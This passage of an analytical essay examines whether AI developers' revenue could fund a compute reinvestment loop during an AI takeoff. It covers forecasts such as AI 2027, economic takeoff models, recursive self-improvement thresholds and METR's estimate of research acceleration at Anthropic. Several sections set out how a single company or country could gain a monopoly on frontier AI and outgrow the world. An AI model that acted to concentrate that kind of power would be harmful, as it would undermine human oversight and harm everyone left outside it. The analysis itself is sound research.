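The best score rises by about 15 points a year, so the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown about that fast for several years. The median estimates assume a slowdown to five- to sevenfold growth a year, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase for every 18 to 21 points or so.

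They then guess how much the leading developer will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and read off when the curve gets there. If growth is constant,

years to wait = ln(revenue at the milestone / current revenue) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the milestone were, for illustration, $500 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic would reach it in about 15 months by growing fivefold a year from $65 billion. Reaching $1 trillion would take only five months longer, so when growth is this fast, misjudging the milestone changes the timing relatively little. The growth rate matters more, since at 2.4-fold a year, reaching $500 billion would take 28 months.

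In this model, unlike in the revenue loop, revenue is a sign of how capable AI has become. Compute growth comes from separate projections, so a developer that earned more than expected wouldn't get any more chips.

The authors acknowledge weaknesses in the method. The formula leaves out profit margins and how much compute a developer uses to serve customers, both of which affect revenue. Even with those held constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of capability. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability than a coding test, and nobody knows how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. The authors tried to allow for some of this when choosing their numbers, and gave the most weight to another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers' work. All three of their methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, but they admit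 that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog also pointed out that if enough developers have competitive models, competition can hold revenue down however capable the models become. Conversely, a developer can gain revenue by taking customers from a rival. In the year to August 2026, Anthropic's run rate grew about 13-fold while OpenAI's slightly more than doubled, although both companies had models near the frontier. The formula can't produce such different results from similar progress.

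Anthropic's revenue growth also seemed to slow soon after the update, while its AI progress seemed to speed up. From the end of July to the end of October, its run rate grew at a pace of only 2.4-fold a year. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and some of that progress may not have been on sale yet. Still, a forecaster who relied on revenue that autumn would have seen a slowdown rather than the acceleration METR estimated.

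The November update moved the authors' forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's estimate. The update lists several ways to extrapolate AI progress, including researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work and Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI, but it does not list revenue.

### Checking the numbers

The table compares *AI 2027* and FutureSearch's median with what has happened. Dollar amounts are in billions, and Anthropic's totals for 2026 assume that the fourth quarter matches the third.

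| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's revenue in 2025 | 14 | OpenAI: 13 |
| Leader's revenue in 2026 | 45 | Anthropic: about 50 |
| Leader's run rate at the end of 2026 | 50 | Anthropic: 81 on October 31 |
| Leader's compute cost in 2025 | 16 | OpenAI: about 16 |
| Leader's compute cost in 2026 | 40 | Anthropic: about 29 |
| World's AI compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million operating |
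| Leader's share of that compute | 9% | OpenAI: 10 to 15% of what was operating |
| FutureSearch's median for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 | 39 | 50 in November 2026 |

This is an impressive record for a scenario published in April 2025, especially on compute. It is more impressive because co-author Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which implies about an 80% chance that reality would be slower.

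OpenBrain's $140 billion in 2027 now looks quite achievable. Anthropic would reach that if its run rate slightly more than doubled each year from October's level, which is slightly slower than its recent growth. Subtracting partners' fees at the early 2026 rate would leave its October run rate at about $67 billion, still above the $50 billion Dean expected for the end of the year.

FutureSearch's revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. OpenAI passed the forecast's mid-2027 median about nine months early. Agents accounted for much of the unexpected revenue across the industry. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Claude Code alone had an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. That was already about two thirds of FutureSearch's median forecast for revenue from all of OpenAI's agents by mid-2027.

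Frontier developers' revenue reached the level forecast in *AI 2027* before some of the capabilities that were supposed to produce it. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario earlier in 2026, it put revenue at 80 percent of the predicted level but AI's contribution to speeding up research at only 17 percent, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts. Kokotajlo replied there that revenue had since risen above the scenario's path. Dean had defended $140 billion as what customers would pay for the scenario's very capable agents, but they were already spending on that scale for agents that still needed a lot of supervision. High revenue is therefore poor evidence that a takeoff has begun. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's effect on the pace of research had moved five months ahead of the scenario, but they based this on METR's estimate rather than on sales.

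The case for a single winner has fared worse. OpenAI had about 70 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate in August 2025, but Anthropic had about 60 percent at the end of October 2026. Some of that change is because Anthropic counts revenue more generously, and on a comparable basis the two may have been nearly level in September. Together they will probably book about $85 billion in revenue in 2026, close to twice what Dean projected for OpenBrain, so the market grew large enough to support two companies of roughly OpenBrain's size.

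*AI 2027* gives one fictional company, OpenBrain, advantages that have in reality been split between OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute budget and share of the world's chips were similar to OpenBrain's. Anthropic has since matched OpenBrain's revenue, but it is on course to spend about a quarter less on compute in 2026 than OpenBrain does in the scenario.

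## Reinvestment in economic models of takeoff

Economists and AI researchers have built and simulated mathematical models of the reinvestment loop. In these models, AI does some of the economy's work, part of the output pays for chips and research, and the extra compute lets AI do more of the work. The models help show how fast the loop could run and what would slow it. They show much less about who would be ahead, because most treat the world as a single economy.

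### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. He measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The effective compute in the largest training run is

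software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If all three double, the training run becomes eight times as large. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

Spending accelerates in the model once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, when investors and governments "wake up" to its potential. From then on, the world's spending on compute doubles about every three years. Davidson based this pace on chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. The largest training run's share of the world's chips also triples every year until it reaches a cap, so at first the run grows mainly through chips diverted from other uses.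 After that, its growth depends on more and better chips, or better software.

Automation raises spending further by making the economy grow faster. If growth rises from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster too. Automation also speeds up research on chips and software, so each dollar buys more effective compute.

This loop doesn't include any company's sales. Davidson wrote that the extra investment could come from developers reinvesting their revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations, and that he modeled neither in detail. He chose a growth rate for spending instead, so the model can't show whether revenue would support it. His rate, a doubling every three years or about 26 percent a year, now looks low, at least for AI chips. Nvidia has twice more than doubled its revenue in a single year.

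| Version of the calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with AI automating research and other work | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied assumptions | 3 |

Four fifths of those runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. In most of the shortest takeoffs, the gap in effective compute is small and many chips are still in other uses, so a developer can cross much of the gap just by buying them.

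Physical equipment limits the reinvestment loop. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines would raise the world's output only about sixfold. Chip research would speed up about a hundredfold before it ran short of equipment, and software research would run short of chips for experiments. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he expected the supply of chips to be the main limit on how many AI systems could run. The model also leaves out delays between building an AI and putting it to work, which matter a lot for a company that depends on sales.

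### Tasks that hold back the rest

The size of the economic gain from automation depends on how well plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. If AI takes over a share *x* of all tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Davidson's formula for the most that unlimited AI could add, rewritten with the elasticity of substitution σ, is

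largest possible gain = [1 / (1 − x)]^(1 / (1 − σ))

It applies when σ is below one, and it leaves out the limit from physical equipment. The table shows how many times larger output could become.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does 50% | AI does 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.67 (Davidson's best guess) | 2.0 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 32 | 1,024 |

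The first row uses the elasticity that Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated for software. If the whole economy resembled software in this respect, automating half of all tasks would raise output by a factor of at most 2.5, instead of 8. That would leave much less money for chips and slow the loop. Davidson called his evidence on this point only weakly relevant, and small changes in σ have very large effects once AI does most of the work.

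### GATE's planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a later model in which investment is a choice instead of an assumed trend. An imaginary planner divides the whole economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner's goal is to maximize the value of consumption over time, with less weight on consumption further in the future. Buying chips reduces consumption this year but increases it later.

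The stock of effective compute, *C*, changes each year by

(g − δ)·C + I·H·S

Here *g* is the growth rate of software efficiency, δ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, *I* is spending on new chips before any extra cost of expanding quickly, *H* is the computation that a dollar of chips provides, and *S* is software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases. GATE sets δ at around 30 percent a year, so without software improvements, a planner who stopped buying chips would lose about a quarter of the stock within a year.

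The second equation turns training compute into automation. Between the point where new automation begins, *C₀*, and the point where AI can do everything, *T*, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C_train / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

where *f₀* is the share at the start and *C_train* is the effective compute in the largest training run, adjusted upward because a model can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. Each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If AI starts at 10 percent and *T* is 10,000 times *C₀*, every tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points.

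Output then depends on three inputs:

Y = F(labor, capital, fixed resources)

Labor combines the work of people and AI, and fixed resources are things like land that nobody can make more of. Doubling labor, machines and fixed resources together doubles output. Doubling only the number of AI workers raises output by less, because human tasks, machines and land become the bottleneck. Users of the model can set how strongly the human tasks hold back the rest.

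In early results that Epoch AI said needed more investigation, the planner could invest more than 10 percent of world output in compute, about 50 times the level at the time. Ten percent of world output today is nearly $12 trillion a year, more than ten times current capital spending on AI.

The planner can't spend the money all at once, because GATE makes fast expansion expensive. If new chips in a year equal *x* times the existing stock, their total cost, measured against the ordinary price of that stock, is

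[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a)

where *a* and χ (chi) set how steeply costs rise. GATE's designers favor values of χ above 2 because chip factories take so long to build. Take *a* = 1 and χ = 3 for illustration. Adding as many chips as already exist costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and adding twice as many costs 4.3 times the ordinary price for each chip. Doubling the pace of expansion therefore takes 3.7 times as much money. With a higher χ, the planner spreads purchases over more years, and automation comes later.

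Uncertainty also slows investment. In one optional version of the model, the planner doesn't know how much compute full automation requires and learns from results along the way. The designers expect this planner to invest less than one who can foresee the returns. Real developers seem to face the same uncertainty.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A reinvestment loop can run for years without accelerating, because new ideas get harder to find as a field advances. For growth to accelerate, the feedback has to outweigh those diminishing returns. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out this condition for an economy with several research sectors, where higher output also pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes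 growth infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI research has already reached that point. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress while researchers, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their condition is

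return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The middle term then has to be above 1/6.5, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

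They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point, compounded. They base this on reports from Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them about four times as productive, and on a 16-point rise in Claude's score since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. At that rate, the loop was a little more than half as strong as it needed to be.

This conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and if the true figure was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 percent. But one estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. They also think the gain per point is rising. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), two of its coauthors call the calibration "very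 loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation covers only the software loop, partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Their fuller model does include spending on compute, and they point out that its "output" can stand for a single company's revenue. The strength of the revenue loop through training compute is then

gain in revenue per index point × 6.5

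The AI Futures Project has observed that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. This means the natural log of revenue, which the condition uses, has risen by roughly 0.15 per point, making the strength of the loop about 1.0. If revenue instead grew tenfold for every 20 points, the strength would be about 0.75.

Those figures are surely too high, because they include growth from diffusion and from customers won from OpenAI, and they assume that a developer can buy more chips without raising their price. But the strengths of the two loops add, so if the software loop is at 0.56, a revenue loop of 0.44 would bring the total to one. Nobody has measured the revenue loop well enough to say whether it is above or below 0.44.

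One of the two loops could also speed up without the other. AI might get much better at making training more efficient, where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting better at the work customers buy. Even the software loop could stall after a burst of progress. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the first. Cutting that step's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but further progress would depend on improving the second step.

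### One economy and no rivals

Davidson's 2023 model and GATE give the same results whether one developer owns all the compute or ten developers own a tenth each. GATE uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. This is reasonable for a study of world output, but it leaves out most of what decides which company wins.

A planner, for example, has no reason to care about the price of AI labor, because a customer's payment to a developer only moves money within the economy. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to its users and competition holds its price at $5. The planner would spend up to $100 to provide it, but the developer would spend at most $5. A developer might also spend heavily to take customers from a rival, which a planner would regard as waste. GATE's 10 percent could therefore be well above or below what competing companies would choose to invest.

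When the model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is read as describing a single company, it also leaves out rivals. But they warn that in an acceleration, model providers with fairly similar technical skill could end up far apart in capability. For a small lead to become a large one this way, bigger developers have to grow faster than smaller ones.

### How accelerating growth widens a lead

If two developers' compute grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. Suppose instead that each developer's growth rate rises with its size. A simple formula with this property is

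C = 1 / (T − t)

where *t* is the time in years and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The growth rate at any moment is also 1/(T − t), so it equals *C*, and a developer with twice the compute grows twice as fast. Give the leader T = 10 and the follower T = 11.

| Year | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Ratio | Ratio if both grow exponentially at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
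| 0 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 9.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 1.1 |

The follower stays exactly one year behind. That lag matters more over time because growth speeds up, not because the follower makes mistakes or loses customers.

Some limit would stop the leader's growth before year 10. If compute can't exceed 10 units, the leader reaches that cap in year 9.9 and the follower reaches it a year later, so the ratio of their compute falls from 11 to 1. The lead lasts only if the leader uses that year to gain an advantage that remains after the follower catches up in compute.

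When diminishing returns instead outweigh the feedback, growth slows as a developer gets bigger, and a smaller developer with the same technology gradually closes the proportional gap. If growth depended only on a developer's own resources, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure would therefore also separate leads that widen from leads that shrink.

Davidson applied the argument to nations in his 2025 essay for Forethought. If AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labor and use the labor to produce more output, so the biggest economy could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. One possible obstacle is that countries that trade grow together, so a country with a quarter of the world economy would fall behind if the other three quarters traded without it. It would need more than half of the world economy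 to outgrow the rest. He thought the United States might reach that share by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. Cutting off trade would be costly, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country whose economy doubled every year or faster would soon recover.

He was most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. He concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

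### From countries to companies

Davidson also sketched how a single company could outgrow the world, and judged it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might gain a temporary lead by automating its research, then secure that lead by buying most of the world's AI compute. It could do this because its demonstrations attracted more investment or because its better algorithms got more out of each chip. Next it would have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world has, which he put at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its factories and robots would have to double every month. He thought this was unlikely to happen right after AI could match people at cognitive work, though he later decided it would be more plausible if an explosion in software progress came first.

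A company could gain a large compute lead over its rivals without taking over the world's factories, so it wouldn't need most of the second step. The first step assumes the monopoly that the revenue loop is supposed to produce. Developers share some things that countries mostly don't, and these help test whether accelerating growth could produce a monopoly.

Developers share suppliers. In the formula, a developer's growth depends only on its own size, but when chips are scarce, neither developer can accelerate unless the other gets less. The lead could still widen. Suppose revenue is proportional to compute raised to a power *b*, and each developer's share of next year's chips equals its share of the two companies' revenue. Then

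next year's ratio = (this year's ratio)^b

With b = 2, a ratio of 1.1 grows to 1.21, 1.46, 2.1 and 4.6 over four years, even though the total number of chips is fixed. With b = 1 it stays at 1.1, and with b = 0.5 it shrinks toward one. So a shortage of chips doesn't stop the leader from pulling further ahead if 10 percent more compute brings in clearly more than 10 percent more revenue. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite starting with less compute, which is evidence against a strong effect of this kind.

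Developers also compete for the same customers, so one can quickly lose its income to a rival, whereas a country can keep producing when its neighbor grows faster. This competition could help the leader pull ahead sooner, or end its lead if the follower releases something better or cheaper. Customers' budgets also limit revenue. If physical equipment limits the world's output to a sixfold increase, as Davidson guesses, a leader's revenue can't keep accelerating for long, however good its models become.

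Ideas probably spread more easily between developers than between countries, through distillation and staff who change employers. Copying keeps a follower from falling far behind only if it shortens the follower's delay. In the example, a follower that always copies the leader after a year still ends up with one eleventh of the leader's compute. If copying cut the delay to a month by year 9.9, the leader would have only 1.8 times the follower's compute. This calculation overstates the effect of copying, because copying doesn't supply any chips.

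Davidson thought a company could stop its technology from spreading more easily than a country could, because a company can coordinate its own decisions. A developer whose AI systems did all its research would also have few employees who could leave with its methods. But a developer that relies on the revenue loop has to keep selling. In discussing nations, Davidson wrote that AI companies would compete to sell their systems to foreign manufacturers, who might keep most of the gains if there were several sellers. The leader could avoid this by selling only its older models, if customers would still pay enough for them to cover the next order of chips.

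## Whether one developer could outbuy its rivals in time

A leader that wants to outbuy its rivals has to compete for chips with companies that make most of their money from advertising, shopping and cloud services. The table shows what some of the largest buyers planned or seemed likely to spend in 2026.

| Company | 2026 budget, in billions of dollars | What the figure covers | Part that serves its own AI models |
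|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 220 | Capital spending | Probably small |
| Alphabet | 195 to 205 | Capital spending | Perhaps half |
| Meta | Up to 145 | Capital spending | Perhaps half |
| OpenAI | Perhaps 35 to 40 | Compute bill (estimate) | Nearly all |
| Anthropic | About 29 | Compute bill | Nearly all |
| ByteDance | About 23 | Capital spending | Unknown |
| Alibaba | About 18 | Capital spending on cloud and AI | Unknown |

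Amazon's budget also pays for warehouses and for chips that Anthropic and other customers rent. The halves for Alphabet and Meta are rough because they come from Epoch AI's guess about how the two used their AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish its compute bill, but its third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $21 billion, and compute made up roughly half of its costs in 2025.

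The Chinese figures are the oldest. The press reported ByteDance's plan in December 2025, and Alibaba's figure is a third of a three-year plan from February 2025, so both companies may well be spending more now. Export controls also limit which chips they can buy.

Anthropic has a lot of cash despite its large compute bill. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and its share offering then raised another $93.5 billion. Even in June, Understanding AI found only two non-bank companies with larger reserves, Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Together, these sums give Anthropic a one-time reserve of about $225 billion, which would cover slightly more than one year of Alphabet's capital spending.

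### The revenue a leader would need

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute, and its adjusted margin would have allowed it to spend about 73 percent. Dividing a rival's annual compute budget by each of these shares gives a range for the annual revenue a leader would need to match that budget.

| Budget to match | Revenue needed at 73 percent | Revenue needed at 58 percent |
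|---|---|---|
| All of Amazon's ($220 billion) | $301 billion | $379 billion |
| All of Alphabet's ($200 billion) | $274 billion | $345 billion |
| Half of Alphabet's ($100 billion) | $137 billion | $172 billion |

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. If it keeps growing at the previous three months' pace, about 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $137 billion around June 2027 and $274 billion around March 2028. PYMNTS gives a lower revenue target for 2028, $190 billion to $200 billion, which would pay for about $142 billion of compute. Anthropic has beaten such forecasts before. Alphabet's budget will also have grown by then, since its finance chief expects capital spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

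The table is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because Alphabet's capital spending buys machines that last for years, while Anthropic mostly pays for compute by the year. If $100 billion of machines last five years, they cost Google $20 billion a year before electricity. Renting the same machines might cost Anthropic $30 billion a year, at the markup in the earlier comparison of the two companies. At a reinvestment share of 73 percent, Anthropic would need $41 billion of additional revenue to cover that. Its run rate rose by $72 billion in the first ten months of 2026, so it could afford to rent as much new capacity as Gemini gets, if that much were available.

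But Anthropic would owe the same rent the next year, plus the rent on enough machines to match Google's new purchases. After five years, the rent would be $150 billion a year, which would require about $205 billion in revenue. That would only match Google's purchases for Gemini, and outbuying Google two to one would take twice as much.

Google's spending has limits too. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, which left its free cash flow at negative $9.1 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that it also raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter. Together that is $41 billion, or 2.4 times Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter. Alphabet's share price fell by around a tenth after the results, so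 shareholders may eventually ask it to spend less.

Alphabet is in a much safer position than Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, counts $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing, about a fifth more than Anthropic's roughly $900 billion. But Alphabet's commitments equal only about two years of its revenue at the current rate, compared with about eleven years for Anthropic.

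### How OpenAI lost its revenue lead

The last two years provide a small test of whether a lead in revenue reinforces itself. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar Anthropic earned, spent more than twice as much on cloud compute, and ended the year with more chips. But in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.50 for every dollar OpenAI earned.

This could encourage a developer that hopes to finance a lead from sales. Within months, customers moved billions of dollars of spending to coding agents they found more useful, even though Anthropic was still the smaller company. Revenue might rise even faster for a developer that built the first AI able to do most office jobs unsupervised.

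However, the same customers can leave just as quickly. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic's growth slowed while OpenAI's picked up. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation, but that is probably not the main reason for Anthropic's slowdown, because OpenAI sells similar products.

Anthropic's operating loss that quarter is weak evidence of trouble. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations, according to Hindustan Times, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects any return to profit to last only a quarter or two.

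Customers can switch developers much faster than a developer can add compute, so the revenue loop probably depends more on how easily customers can leave than on how easily they can join. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic earned $10.8 billion more than OpenAI, though different accounting explains some of that difference. If Anthropic spent 73 percent of the full $10.8 billion on compute, it could buy $7.9 billion worth, about as much as Alphabet spent on capital projects every two weeks in the third quarter. Anthropic raised far more, $93.5 billion, by selling new shares to investors attracted by its growth.

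### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

If AI research speeds up enough, the race could be over before a developer can use its revenue to get more chips. The strongest public evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

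By one estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), at least on tasks with a clear definition of success.

The main public measurement supporting this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which would make it the better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research.

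The result depends heavily on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this last number may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

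METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in research caused about 80 percent of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR considered these quick Slack polls very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

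Outsiders can't properly check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access. Mother Jones notes that a co-author of the report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

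The AI Futures Project responded by moving its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance even in their most aggressive forecaster's model. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best ones in the world but no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

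Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several methods agree on 2027, but most of them extrapolate from the same recent acceleration at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

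Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, where models at OpenAI and Google reliably finish only tasks that take a person minutes. He also thinks Anthropic accelerated partly because it was catching up with the frontier. METR's lower figure for all developers supports this explanation. But catching up can't explain progress after Anthropic reached the frontier, and METR believes AI's contribution grew over the year.

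Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR rules out only training compute, so extra spending on experiments, data or staff could still have contributed. OpenAI's November report found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. If AI assistance alone doubled the pace of research, OpenAI, which also uses it heavily, should probably have seen a larger increase.

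The revenue loop matters more if spending caused the acceleration, because a developer with more revenue can then buy more progress. If AI caused it, a developer can speed up without selling anything, and its rivals' budgets matter less.

### Orders placed before a takeoff

Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Subtracting that lead time from four of the AI Futures Project's dates for automated research gives the latest that a developer could have placed an ordinary order for chips and had them by then.

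| Research automated by | Latest time to order chips | Anthropic's run rate at that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | August 2025 to February 2026 | $5 billion to $14 billion |
| September 2027 | March to September 2026 | Under $30 billion to $71 billion |
| December 2027 | June to December 2026 | About $50 billion to more than $80 billion |
| Mid-2028 | Early to mid-2027 | Not yet known |

In the first three rows, the deadline for ordering falls before 2027, so revenue from 2027 would arrive too late. A developer's position would depend on what it had already ordered, and therefore on what lenders and suppliers had believed about its future a year earlier.

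A developer could still rent machines at short notice. If a takeoff lasted six months and Anthropic's run rate stayed at $81 billion, it would earn about $40 billion. It would have $6 billion left after its usual costs if those took the same share of revenue as in the third quarter. If short-term compute costs 50 percent more than usual, that $6 billion would buy as much as $4 billion would under a long contract. This would add a fifth to the compute Anthropic gets for its usual six-month bill of about $20 billion. Its cash reserves are nearly 40 times as large as that $6 billion. In a takeoff this short, cash and existing chips would matter far more than new sales.

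A takeoff that lasts several years gives a developer time to turn revenue into chips, but it also gives rivals time to catch up. The leader completes the loop only if its advantage lasts from the sale until the new chips are running. Even GPT-4's unusually long lead was slightly shorter than the shortest usual wait for new chips, and later models have led for much less time. A developer can stay ahead longer by replacing its own model with a better one, but the fall in OpenAI's share of revenue suggests that this is hard to keep doing.

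Revenue could matter most in a takeoff of perhaps one to three years, if the leader's research speeds up more than its rivals' does. Suppose a leader starts four months ahead and then progresses at 1.9 times the old pace for a year, while its follower stays at the old pace. The leader would end the year almost 15 months ahead, measured at the follower's speed. That is long enough for some of the chips it orders to arrive before the follower catches up. If the follower also sped up, to 1.4 times the old pace, it would need only about seven months to reach the leader's year-end position, which is too soon for the chips to arrive first.

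In this example, AI research creates the lead and revenue only helps keep it. If every developer's research speeds up equally, revenue has to create the lead by itself, and the leader has less time to outspend the same rich rivals.

### Models and chips kept off the market

A developer can also earn much less than it could, because it doesn't have to sell its best model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's acceleration came from internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic hadn't released them when METR published its report. They could speed up its research but earned nothing from customers, so revenue was a poor guide to how far ahead the company was.

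A developer that keeps chips for research also gives up sales. Anthropic couldn't meet demand in the first half of 2026, when it earned $6.84 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers, going by the figures in Tom's Hardware. Moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers might therefore have brought in up to $6.8 billion, raising revenue by about 40 percent. The gain would probably have been smaller, since the customers still waiting may not have been willing to pay as much.

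That sacrifice grows as AI becomes more useful for research. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If 1,000 employees each used $20,000 worth on 250 working days, that would be $5 billion a year at list prices, a tenth of OpenAI's revenue run rate. A developer that expects its AI to improve itself within months would be foolish to give up much of this internal use for revenue it can't turn into chips in time.

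Safety concerns could stop sales. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported him. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators but otherwise won't slow down on its own.

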